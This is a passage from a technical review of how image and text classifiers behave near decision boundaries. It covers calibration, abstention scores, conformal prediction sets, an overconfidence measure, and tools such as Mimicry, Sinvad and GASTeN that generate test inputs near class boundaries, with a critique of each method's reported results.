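fDBD had the best averages of these four detectors and added almost no computing time, but on ImageNet it still missed half of the unfamiliar images. It wasn't best on every set either. For textures, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 12% and fDBD 38%.

Dividing by the distance from the average raised the mean AUC on ImageNet from 0.865 to 0.893, although that distance was nearly useless on its own, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59. The detector also improved as Liu and Qin averaged over more classes, and it was weakest when they used only the nearest boundary. The average over all classes measures how far the predicted class is ahead of the other classes overall. An image on the boundary between classes A and B can therefore have a high average if every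 other class is far behind. This makes the average reasonable for detecting unfamiliar inputs but wrong for measuring closeness to a boundary.

### Calibration, and what a tie means

A classifier is calibrated if its top probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify 70% of the inputs to which it gives a top probability of 0.7. The usual test sorts predictions into bins by top probability and measures the gap between average top probability and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

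Neural networks are often overconfident. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 1,000 held-out images. The network's top probability averaged 0.981, but it classified 92.4% of the images correctly. Its expected calibration error on the full test set was 0.049.

At a tie, the classifier gives two classes equal scores, but the classes may not be equally likely. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of benign and malignant images and is perfectly calibrated for that mixture. If benign cases are nine times as common as malignant ones in a clinic, and images of each kind look the same as in training, an image exactly on the boundary has a 90% chance of being benign. Changing the temperature can't correct this. Adding ln 9, or about 2.2, to the benign logit would, but it would also move the boundary.

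Calibration also describes an average over many inputs. A classifier could give A and B a probability of 0.5 each for a thousand images, half of them clearly A and half clearly B. It would be perfectly calibrated on these images, but the ties would come from what it failed to learn, not from ambiguity in the images.

### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

A classifier that can abstain gives an answer only when a confidence score is above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. AURC, a common measure of the score's quality, is the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

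Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible score from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. The best score ranks inputs by how much more likely they are among correctly classified inputs than among misclassified ones. This gives the same order as the odds that the answer is right. If the top probability p_a is calibrated, those odds are:

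p_a / (1 − p_a)

They rise with the top probability p_a, so p_a is then an optimal score. If the top two classes also hold nearly all the probability, the logit margin gives almost the same ranking, so it is close to optimal too.

Without that second condition, ranking inputs by closeness to the boundary can give a different order from ranking them by chance of error. In the earlier 19-class example, u has a top probability of 0.50 and a logit margin of 0.223, while v has a top probability of 0.20 and a logit margin of 0.511. If the classifier is calibrated, it is right about inputs like u half the time and about inputs like v only a fifth of the time. Yet a logit-margin cut-off between 0.223 and 0.511 would accept v and reject u.

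Heng and Soh compared the scores on CLIP, which matches images to text, on EVA, an image classifier, and on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to classify Amazon reviews. The image tests included ordinary ImageNet pictures, sketches, renditions and corrupted photographs. The table gives AURC in percent.

| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, mean of 7 tests | EVA, mean of 4 tests | DistilBERT, reviews |
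|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 9.08 | 8.43 | 5.43 | 12.2 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 5.67 | 4.11 | 12.4 |
| Nearest training features | 10.5 | 9.83 | 5.56 | 19.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 5.89 | 4.31 | 12.4 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit margin | 3.98 | 5.01 | 4.00 | 12.0 |

The logit margin clearly beat the top probability on images but did slightly worse on reviews. Heng and Soh link the margin's advantage to its ranking, which stays the same at any temperature, but they didn't test whether recalibrating the top probability would make it perform as well.

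The paper's own score, Δ-KNN, compares an input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. It worked far better than distance to the training data in general, and adding the logit margin improved it further, so the two scores are partly complementary. However, Δ-KNN needs labelled examples.

Another option is the weight-normalised distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. DARTS, a training method for image classifiers, uses this distance both as its confidence score and in its loss. The loss pushes correctly classified examples away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it, so that closeness becomes a better sign of error.

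On ImageNet, most of the benefit came from using the distance as the score, not from DARTS training. Replacing the top probability with the distance cut AURC from 7.83% to 5.39% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and DARTS training lowered it only slightly further, to 5.35%. Training helped more with one CIFAR-10 network, where AURC for the distance fell from 0.65% to 0.44%. But on a CIFAR-100 network trained with DARTS, the distance had a higher AURC than the top probability, 7.69% compared with 7.45%.

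These comparisons don't show whether the distance beats the logit margin as a score. When the logit margin replaced the distance in DARTS training, AURC rose from 0.44% to 3.58%, but this tests the margin as a training objective, not as a score. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks have last-layer weight vectors of similar length in roughly evenly spread directions. If the lengths and angles were exactly equal, ‖w_a − w_b‖ would be the same for every pair of classes, and the distance and the logit margin would rank inputs identically. The two can differ more for related classes, such as breeds of dog, whose weights are more alike.

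Distance to a class's typical features differs from distance to its boundary. Gogulapati measured how far each CIFAR-10 image's features were from the average for its predicted class. This score had an AUC of 0.822 for detecting errors, while top probability and entropy each had an AUC of 0.923. Combining all three in a logistic regression gave only 0.881. The 5,000 images ranked most reliable included 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 34 when ranked by the combination and 48 when ranked by distance alone.

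Gogulapati also measured what share of test images each score could accept with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, entropy accepted 84.8% and the combination 80.6%. With 250, entropy accepted 70.8%, while neither the combination nor distance alone could meet the guarantee at any cut-off. The experiment used one training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, so it isn't evidence against Δ-KNN or distance to the boundary.

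A confidence score doesn't change which of a system's answers are correct. If the system is right on a share p of all cases and uses the score to choose a share c to answer, its accuracy on those can't exceed p/c. *One Score, Two Decisions* applies this limit to the diagnosis of very rare diseases. The best of eight small language models put the right disease first in 4.6% of cases, so if it answered only 10% of cases, at most 46% of its answers could be right.

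The choice of score matters a lot for more accurate systems. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that ranks genes, ranked the correct gene first in 13.3% of 939 very rare cases, using only the patients' clinical findings. Among the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the top two candidates, it was right 29.0% of the time (95% interval 17.7% to 42.7%). Selecting cases by the top score alone gave at most 4.3%, because many cases tied for the highest values.

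The margin was less useful for deciding whether the list contained any right answer. In a test on scientific abstracts, the researchers removed some of the relevant documents. The margin was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was right, with an AUC of 0.836 against 0.764, but it was the worst of three scores at showing whether any relevant document remained. The margin discards information about how well the candidates fit overall, as it does when images are scored against prompts.

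A cut-off on the margin can also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In the same study's diagnostic system, the margin grew with the number of findings in a patient's record. None of the 217 patients with one or two findings passed the cut-off, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Yet the system was right for 19.4% of those with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven.

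### Prediction sets

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can return every class that is still plausible. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true class at a set rate. With the logit margin as the score and an allowed error rate of 10%, the procedure is:

1. For each of 1,000 labelled calibration images, subtract the true class's logit from the highest logit of any other class. The result is negative if the classifier was right.
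2. Sort the results and take the 901st smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new image, calculate the same score for every class and return all classes at or below the cut-off.

If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true class with at least 90% probability. This probability is an average over images and possible calibration samples, so it can be lower for difficult images.

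With a cut-off of 1.0, the sets are {A, B} for x1, {A, B, C} for x2, {C} for x3 and {A, B} for x4. For any non-negative cut-off, the procedure returns every class whose logit is within that amount of the highest. This is the largest set S whose subset gap in logits is at most the cut-off. Conformal prediction therefore fixes a limit on the subset gap and finds the classes, rather than computing the gap for a given set of classes.

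Boman compared this score with several others, using both Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors rather than the difference between them. If z is the vector of logits and b is the nearest tie, with the two relevant logits replaced by their average, the cosine distance is:

1 − ‖b‖ / ‖z‖

Temperature has no effect on this distance, because it scales both vectors equally, but adding the same amount to every logit changes it. For the chicken image, adding 5 to all three logits lowers the distance from 0.063 to 0.003.

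The benchmark measures the average number of classes in a set, over allowed error rates from 0.1% to the classifier's own error rate. A smaller average is better. The margin row uses logits and gives the better of the Euclidean and cosine results.

| Score | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B16, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin distance | 8.12 | 9.54 | 5.35 | 1.11 |
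| Distance to class average | 8.53 | 6.88 | 2.78 | 1.08 |
| First-order feature distance | 7.64 | 8.39 | 4.25 | 1.12 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 11.4 | 4.92 | 1.35 |

RAPS adds up the probabilities from the most likely class downwards and penalises low-ranked classes. Boman used the same RAPS parameters throughout, so tuning them might improve the method. The first-order feature distance estimates how far the features would have to move for the network to give a class a probability of 1.

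The margin did well for a score that needs only the logits, but distance to the class average was usually better, most clearly on CIFAR-100. The distance score uses labelled calibration examples to find where each class's outputs lie, while the margin uses the classifier's boundaries unchanged. Boman also reports the best version of each score, which slightly favours distance to the class average because it had more versions.

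Probability margins consistently performed badly. If the leading class has a probability of 0.99, classes at 0.009 and 0.000001 have almost equal probability margins of 0.981 and 0.990, but their logit margins are 4.7 and 13.8. A cut-off on probability margins that is loose enough to include an unlikely true class may therefore also admit many far less likely classes.

The margin was also poor at leaving out rare classes. Boman reduced ten CIFAR-100 classes to a tenth of their usual frequency and set a separate cut-off for each class. Each rare class made up about 0.1% of the images but appeared in 27.8% of the sets with the Euclidean margin, 20.1% with the cosine margin, and 6.8% with the best version of the class-average score.

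### Measuring overconfidence on ambiguous images

Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous images, so they provide little evidence of how a classifier handles ambiguity. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues generate such images and measure how far a classifier's predictions on them are from 0.5. Their generator, AmbiGAN, extends GASTeN by using fifty classifiers for guidance instead of one. The classifiers differ in design and are trained on separate parts of the data, and the generator is trained to produce images on which their average prediction is 0.5.

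The fifty classifiers' predictions can average 0.5 because all of them predict 0.5, or because 25 are certain of one class and 25 of the other. The second pattern suggests a lack of knowledge, so an average of 0.5 doesn't prove that the image is ambiguous. Also requiring a small spread between the predictions would help distinguish the two cases.

Teixeira and colleagues call their measure of overconfidence hubris:

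hubris = 1 − exp( −KL(ŷ‖Ref) / KL(U‖Ref) )

Here ŷ is the distribution of the classifier's predictions over the whole set of images, Ref puts all its probability on 0.5, and U is uniform between 0 and 1. Hubris therefore scores a set of predictions rather than a single one, and the formula is for two classes.

The formula can't be used as written, because Ref gives zero probability to everything except 0.5, which makes both divergences infinite and their ratio undefined. One solution is to sort predictions into bins and replace the zeros with a small constant. With 11 bins and a constant of one millionth, a classifier that always predicts 0.65 and one that always predicts 0.99 both have a hubris of 0.74, because both predictions fall outside the middle bin and the score doesn't depend on how far outside they are.

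It is better to treat each prediction as a two-class distribution, calculate its divergence from (0.5, 0.5), and average over the images. A fully certain prediction has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693, and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 average ln 2 − ½, or 0.193. Always predicting 0.65 then gives a hubris of 0.21, always predicting 0.99 gives 0.96, and the maximum is 0.972. The published results fit this version, since the highest is 0.97, which the 11-bin version could not reach.

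Teixeira and colleagues generated 5,000 images in each of three runs for three tasks. They fine-tuned and tested two pre-trained image models, ConvNeXt and ViT, measuring accuracy on the original images and hubris on the generated ones.

| Task | ConvNeXt accuracy | ConvNeXt hubris | ViT accuracy | ViT hubris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8 or 9 | 99.95% | 0.97 | 99.07% | 0.89 |
| Dress or T-shirt | 98.30% | 0.96 | 93.97% | 0.80 |
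| Pneumonia or normal chest X-ray | 95.38% | 0.97 | 90.63% | 0.92 |

ConvNeXt was more accurate on every task but almost as overconfident as the measure allows. On a separate set of ambiguous digits made by other researchers, the scores were similar, at 0.97 for ConvNeXt and 0.92 for ViT.

ViT's lower hubris doesn't show that it recognises ambiguity better, because a high enough temperature brings hubris close to zero by moving predictions towards 0.5 on clear and ambiguous images alike. Hubris therefore needs to be used alongside a calibration test on ordinary images. People also need to check the generated images, as Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge for the X-rays. If an image is plainly an 8, hubris would wrongly penalise a confident answer of 8.

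A version for a chosen set S could use r, the prediction restricted to S and rescaled to sum to 1, and average its divergence from equal probabilities over the images. The denominator would become the average divergence for a random r:

ln |S| − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/|S|)

This is 0.193 for two classes, as before, and 0.265 for three. The maximum hubris rises with it, from 0.972 to 0.984, so scores for sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

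Because r leaves out the outside mass, x3 would have a hubris of zero for S = {A, B}. The outside mass therefore needs to be reported separately. The test images would also have to be ambiguous between all the classes in S and no others. For example, an image that could be an 8 or a 9 but not a 3 can't test a classifier's hubris on all three.

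## Generating inputs near a chosen boundary

Ordinary test sets contain few inputs near any particular boundary. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that a classifier gave two digits a probability of 40% to 60% each on only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and these covered only 10 of the 45 pairs of digits. Someone who wants to see how the classifier separates 3s from 8s may find no suitable image and have to make one.

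Images generated near the boundary show whether it is in a sensible place. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, expect a good digit classifier to fail on a 5 only when the 5 is unreadable or could be mistaken for a 6. If images on the boundary are still plainly 5s, the classifier has a fault worth fixing. They asked 20 crowdworkers to assess boundary images from two digit classifiers, and the better-trained classifier had fewer boundary images that were still valid digits.

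### From a measure to a search

A measure of closeness becomes a search objective when a program changes an input repeatedly and keeps the changes that lower the measure. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Choose a source class and one or more rivals, which together form S. Start from an input that the classifier assigns to the source class.
2. Choose a generator, a model that turns a list of numbers (a latent vector) into a realistic image. The search changes the latent vector instead of the pixels.
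3. Minimise the measure. An evolutionary algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of candidates, needs only the classifier's outputs. A gradient search also needs access to the network's internals.
4. Confirm the tie by computing the subset gap of the finished image.
5. Check that the image looks real, using human raters or a comparison with real data.

It is safest to confirm the tie on the saved file, because saving can round the pixel values. Rounding to 256 levels typically shifts each value by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradient of the logit gap has length 4, rounding typically moves the gap by about 0.0045. Two classes with probabilities near 0.5 that differ by 0.0001 have a logit gap of 0.0002, so rounding can easily undo a tie that precise.

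The choice of generator matters because a score computed from the classifier's outputs doesn't measure how the image looks. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searched for images that produced a chosen level of "surprise" in the classifier's activations. It ran the same search over the pixels of an image and over the latent vector of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Both searches met the objective about equally well, but the pixel search produced static and the latent search produced something like a digit. There is no reason to expect a measure of closeness to the boundary to do better at keeping images recognizable.

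For boundary testing, Kang and colleagues' tool, Sinvad, runs an untargeted search that minimises the latent distance from the starting image and rejects any candidate that has not changed class. To check that the results were near a boundary, they switched off random neurons and measured how much the predictions varied. On MNIST, the variation was 0.75 for the generated images and 0.14 for ordinary test images.

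Riccio and Tonella's tool DeepJanus represents a digit's outline as a set of curves and moves their control points to find pairs of similar images, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. It keeps an archive of the best pairs and rewards new ones that differ from them, because evolutionary searches tend to settle in one small region. The method needs a workable model of the inputs, which exists for pen strokes and simulated roads but not for photographs in general.

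### Closing in from both sides

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) uses a more direct method, DeepDIG. It trains one autoencoder to alter images of class s slightly so that the classifier outputs t, and a second to alter the resulting images so that the classifier outputs s again. This gives two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. A binary search then classifies the midpoint between them, substitutes it for the endpoint with the same class, and repeats until the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001.

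Karimi and colleagues define the boundary as the set of inputs where s and t have equal probability, which includes inactive ties. But their search can't return an inactive tie, because it fails as soon as the midpoint belongs to a third class. How often that happens depends heavily on the two starting images. For one pair of classes per dataset, the table shows the share of searches that succeeded when starting from random pairs of training images and when starting from pairs that were close in feature space.

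| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, convolutional | 98.9% | 16.0% | 33.5% |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | 93.2% | 30.6% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

A straight line between two ordinary images of different classes therefore often runs through a third class's region. When the simpler methods did succeed, the results looked like one image laid over another, such as a pullover with trousers showing through.

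### Sampling realistic ties

Bayes-TrEx, the tool of Booth and colleagues, treats the problem as sampling. It draws latent vectors in proportion to how plausible they are under the generator, multiplied by how well the classifier's output matches a target. For a tie between A and B, the target has two parts:

- |p_A − p_B| should be close to 0.
- The smaller of p_A and p_B, minus the largest probability of any other class, should be close to 0.5.

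The second quantity can reach 0.5 only at the balance point, so it excludes inactive ties and penalises outside mass. It is 0.42 for x1, 0.18 for x2 and −0.65 for x3. With the standard deviation of 0.05 that Booth and colleagues used for each part, x1 has about a quarter of the weight of a perfect match and x2 has about a billionth. The sampler would therefore practically never return an image like x2, even though x2 is exactly on the A/B boundary.

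The sampler found ties for 38 pairs of digits, compared with 10 in the test set, and for 28 pairs of clothing classes, compared with 12. It found none between 0 and 7, which may mean that no realistic image lies there or that the sampler missed it. Some of the tied images would not confuse a person. The one between 3 and 7, for example, is clearly a 7. Images tied among more than two digits were especially blurry, and Booth and colleagues point out that a person might not know how to draw one either.

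### Mimicry

Mimicry, the tool of Weißl and colleagues, uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent vector has several layers. In the StyleGAN2 version, the first three layers mostly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Mimicry works as follows:

1. Generate an image of the source class, and draw again if the classifier assigns it to another class.
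2. Take the second most probable class as the target and generate an example of it.
3. Mix the two latent vectors layer by layer: w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g. Here w₀ belongs to the source image, w_g to the target image, and each layer has its own weight κ. With κ at 0.8 for the shape layers and 0.3 for the colour layers, the result has mostly the source's shape and mostly the target's colours.
4. Classify the mixture, score it, and let an evolutionary algorithm propose new weights.

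The score has two parts. The first is the dynamic confidence balance, which for a single rival is twice the confusion distance. The second rewards solutions whose mixing weights differ from those already tried. Because it compares weights rather than images, two solutions that count as novel can still look alike.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad and DeepJanus on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), CIFAR-10 and the first ten classes of ImageNet. DeepJanus could handle only the first three. The target was ten boundary images per class, and each tool could use up to 15,000 predictions per image, or 1.5 million per dataset.

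Mimicry's images were closer to the balance point on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The comparison favours Mimicry because its objective rewards a balance between two classes, and the evaluation distance is small only when two classes balance. Kang and colleagues designed Sinvad to minimise something else. Sinvad's stopping rule also ended its searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the smallest possible budget. However, Sinvad was much faster, taking about 3 seconds per 15,000 predictions on MNIST compared with Mimicry's 79, and 8 seconds compared with 413 on ImageNet.

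The escape ratio is the share of generated images for which the source class is no longer among the two most probable classes.

| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| SVHN | 1% | 23% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | – |
| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | – |

More than half of Sinvad's ImageNet images had left the source class's boundary altogether. But a low escape ratio doesn't guarantee that the images are on the intended boundary. If the source is A and the chosen rival is B, an image that ends up between A and C doesn't count as an escape. Neither does an image like x3, where C is far ahead of both, if A is slightly ahead of B, because A is then in second place.

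About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each tool and ticked every class they recognised. Boundary preservation is the sum of the rates at which they recognised the source class and the target class. Validity is the rate at which they recognised at least one class.

| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.882 (validity 0.965) | 0.628 (0.790) | 0.780 (0.830) |
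| Fashion MNIST | 0.697 (0.944) | 0.481 (0.757) | 0.474 (0.816) |
| SVHN | 0.565 (0.865) | 0.366 (0.673) | 0.405 (0.790) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.559 (0.803) | 0.375 (0.589) | – |
| ImageNet | 0.252 (0.711) | 0.307 (0.707) | – |

The sum doesn't show how much each class contributes, which is an important difference between the methods. On MNIST, DeepJanus's 0.780 consists of 0.690 for the source digit and 0.090 for the target, so people mostly saw the original digit. Mimicry's 0.882 consists of 0.460 and 0.422, which is what an ambiguous image should produce. On CIFAR-10, however, Mimicry's two parts were 0.470 and 0.089, so people rarely saw the second class even though the classifier had the two nearly tied.

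On ImageNet, people usually recognised some class in Mimicry's images, but seldom the source or target class, and Sinvad scored higher. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mainly blurs the starting image, which leaves the original animal recognisable at that resolution, while Mimicry can mix two animals into something unfamiliar. With only ten images per tool, the difference between the scores (0.252 and 0.307) is weak evidence that either tool is better. The experiments covered only pairs of classes, so they provide no evidence about points where three or more classes meet.

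### Truncation and later generators

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, added a control called truncation, which moves a latent vector towards the average one, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the vector stays the same, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Vectors closer to the average produce images that look more typical but vary less.

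A starting image must be correctly classified, with a top probability and a probability margin above set minimums, so that the search doesn't begin with a poor image. The boundary search itself looks for a small margin. The adaptive version retries rejected images at lower values of ψ until they pass. The search then mixes in a rival class and uses binary search to find the smallest amount of mixing that changes the prediction. A simpler version skips the mixing and lowers ψ until the prediction changes. With mixing, the altered image must also stay similar to the one before it, under fixed limits on structural similarity and Euclidean distance. Finally, two people judge whether the image is a valid example of its class.

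| Dataset | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, best fixed ψ | Mixing, adaptive ψ | Truncation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2% | 4.4% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | 5.3% | 6.1% | 13.0% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

The paper calls these percentages fault rates and defines the fault rate as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong. However, the published numbers equal the number of validated images divided by the number of starting seeds, so they measure how many attempts a usable fault takes. Truncation alone was about twice as productive as any other method on Fashion MNIST, although the abstract favours mixing over truncation alone. A different method did best on each dataset. Each percentage is based on 11 to 25 validated images. On MNIST, 12 of the 15 valid faults from the adaptive version came from starting images that the acceptance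 rule had at first rejected.

A changed prediction shows that the search has crossed a boundary, but not that it stopped nearby. If an image keeps its class at ψ = 0.70 and loses it at 0.60, the boundary is somewhere between those values, and the saved image may be well past it.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, the newest tool from some of Mimicry's developers, which no longer searches for ties. HyNeA uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. For each image, it adjusts a small trainable add-on to the model until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. The paper reports 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators at similar running times. Searching for a chosen wrong answer may be better for finding faults, but an input that the classifier confidently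 gets wrong can be far from any boundary.

### Training a generator to aim at the boundary

GASTeN puts the search into the training of the generator. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. After ordinary training, GASTeN adds the confusion distance to the generator's loss:

loss = realism loss + α|p − 0.5|

Here p is the classifier's probability for one of two classes, and α sets the weight of ambiguity relative to realism. Afterwards, the generator can produce any number of near-boundary images without a new search.

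In GASTeNv2, Teixeira and colleagues changed the network architecture and replaced the confusion distance with a Gaussian loss:

α [ ½ ln σ² + (p − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ]

Because σ² is fixed during training, the first term of the new loss is constant and the rest is a squared distance with weight α/(2σ²). Doubling σ² therefore has the same effect on training as halving α, although the paper presents σ² as a separate control over how far an image's p may be from 0.5. The main change is that the new loss uses squared distance instead of absolute distance. With α = 30, the old loss pulls p towards 0.5 with a constant slope of 30. With α = 1 and σ² = 0.005, the new slope is 200 times the distance from 0.5, which is weaker than the old slope when p is between 0.35 and 0.65 and stronger outside that range.

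The table shows results for classifiers of three sizes that tell 5s from 3s. Each cell gives the share of 10,000 generated images with p between 0.4 and 0.6, followed by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A lower FID means the generated images are more like real ones.

| Filters in classifier | Original GASTeN | New architecture, old loss | New architecture, Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26%, FID 5.8 | 68%, FID 20.5 | 66%, FID 26.6 |
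| 2 | 20%, FID 7.8 | 48%, FID 20.7 | 55%, FID 28.6 |
| 4 | 16%, FID 11.8 | 46%, FID 24.7 | 51%, FID 32.8 |

Most of the gain came from the new architecture. The Gaussian loss added a little for two classifiers and nothing for the third, and FID got worse in all three cases. Some worsening is expected, because ambiguous digits differ from ordinary ones and that difference raises FID. But this doesn't explain all of it, since for the smallest classifier, the near-boundary images alone had an FID of 9.2 with the original GASTeN and 20.1 with the new architecture. Teixeira and colleagues judged the images by eye to be of very similar quality. They also found that two of the original version's runs on 7s and 1s collapsed into producing nearly identical images, while none of the new version's did.

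A two-class classifier has no inactive ties and no outside mass, so these experiments avoid the main difficulties of a chosen boundary.

### Selecting boundary data for training

Near-boundary images can also serve as training data, provided they resemble real ones. LiBaGS, from Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, leaves the generating to other tools and chooses from a pool of candidates. Each candidate's importance is a product of three terms:

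r = exp(−Δ²/(2τ²)) × H(p) × b

Δ is the probability margin between the top two classes, τ sets the width of the band that counts as near the boundary, H is entropy, and b is a score from 0 to 1 for how close the candidate's features are to those of real data. Because the terms multiply, even a perfectly ambiguous noise image scores close to zero if its b is near zero. The method then subtracts a measure of how many real examples the region already has, so it favours boundary areas where real data are sparse.

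LiBaGS stops adding examples when the estimated gain from one more is too small. For a region with importance r that already holds n examples, real or synthetic, this gain is r/(n(n + 1)), so it falls from r/2 after one example to r/12 after three. Selected images near a tie also get soft labels, which split the label between the classes roughly in proportion to the classifier's probabilities.

| Task | No synthetic data | Best rival method | LiBaGS |
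|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking crescents | 88.6% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Handwritten 3 or 8 | 93.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Photograph of a cat or dog | 80.4% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

LiBaGS had the highest average accuracy on all three tasks, but it led the best rival by at most 0.24 percentage points, and results varied by 1.6 to 3.2 points between the five runs. The digits task gives the clearest evidence for the extra terms, because choosing candidates by uncertainty alone gave 93.9% accuracy, no better than adding no candidates. The crescents task favours the method because Moturu and colleagues deliberately left a gap in the real data near the boundary.

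All three tasks have two classes, so they don't test the conflict between entropy and the margin that can arise with three or more. If τ is 0.1 and b is 1, x2 has an importance of 1.27 and x1 only 0.90, because the probability on C and D raises x2's entropy. A tie between C and D also counts as much as one between A and B, so anyone interested only in the A/B boundary would have to replace the top-two margin with the subset gap. The realism term can also penalize genuine but rare kinds of images, since they may look unlike the real data collected so far.

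### What each objective rewards

Suppose a search for the boundary of S = {A, B} has produced x1, x2 and x3, and has to keep one.

| Objective | Choice | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| KL(u‖p) | x1 | Rejects real boundary images that have some outside mass |
| Subset gap | x2 | Accepts images that also resemble a third class |
| Confusion distance for A and B | x2 or x3 | Accepts inactive ties |
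| Top-two margin | x2 | Accepts ties between any two classes |

These choices follow from the formulas. Of the experiments in this section, only the GASTeNv2 comparison changed the closeness term while keeping the rest of the generator the same, and it compared two versions of one pairwise measure. Mimicry, Sinvad and DeepJanus differ in generator, search method and objective, so Mimicry's better results can't be credited to its objective. None of these studies tested a divergence, a margin and a pairwise objective with the same generator.

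The failures are fairly easy to spot in the output. If a tie is inactive, the predicted class is outside S. DeepDIG's failed binary searches suggest that third classes often interfere, so a search with a purely pairwise objective needs to end with a check of the subset gap.

If the top two classes change between the start and end of a search, the search has drifted to another boundary. This can happen with any objective that follows the current runner-up, including Mimicry's, and the escape ratio detects it only when the source class drops out of the top two. Keeping the rival class fixed prevents this drift, but more searches may get stuck.

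Noise images get excellent scores even though people can't identify anything in them, as Kang and colleagues showed directly. Switching to another output score won't fix this, because noise can produce any of the probability vectors in the table. The fix has to come from the generator, a realism term like the one in LiBaGS, or human raters.

Counting the final class pairs shows whether a tool's results concentrate on one rival. If 9 is the runner-up for most 4s, a tool that always targets the runner-up will mostly produce images between 4 and 9. Weißl and colleagues measured how evenly results were spread over rival classes, and found that Mimicry's were spread significantly more evenly than Sinvad's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on the three simpler datasets. Mimicry's novelty term doesn't address concentration on one rival, because it compares mixing weights rather than rival classes.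 A tester who needs several boundaries can give each rival its own share of the search budget. For a single pair, the tester can keep an archive of images, as DeepJanus does, to avoid collecting the same one many times.
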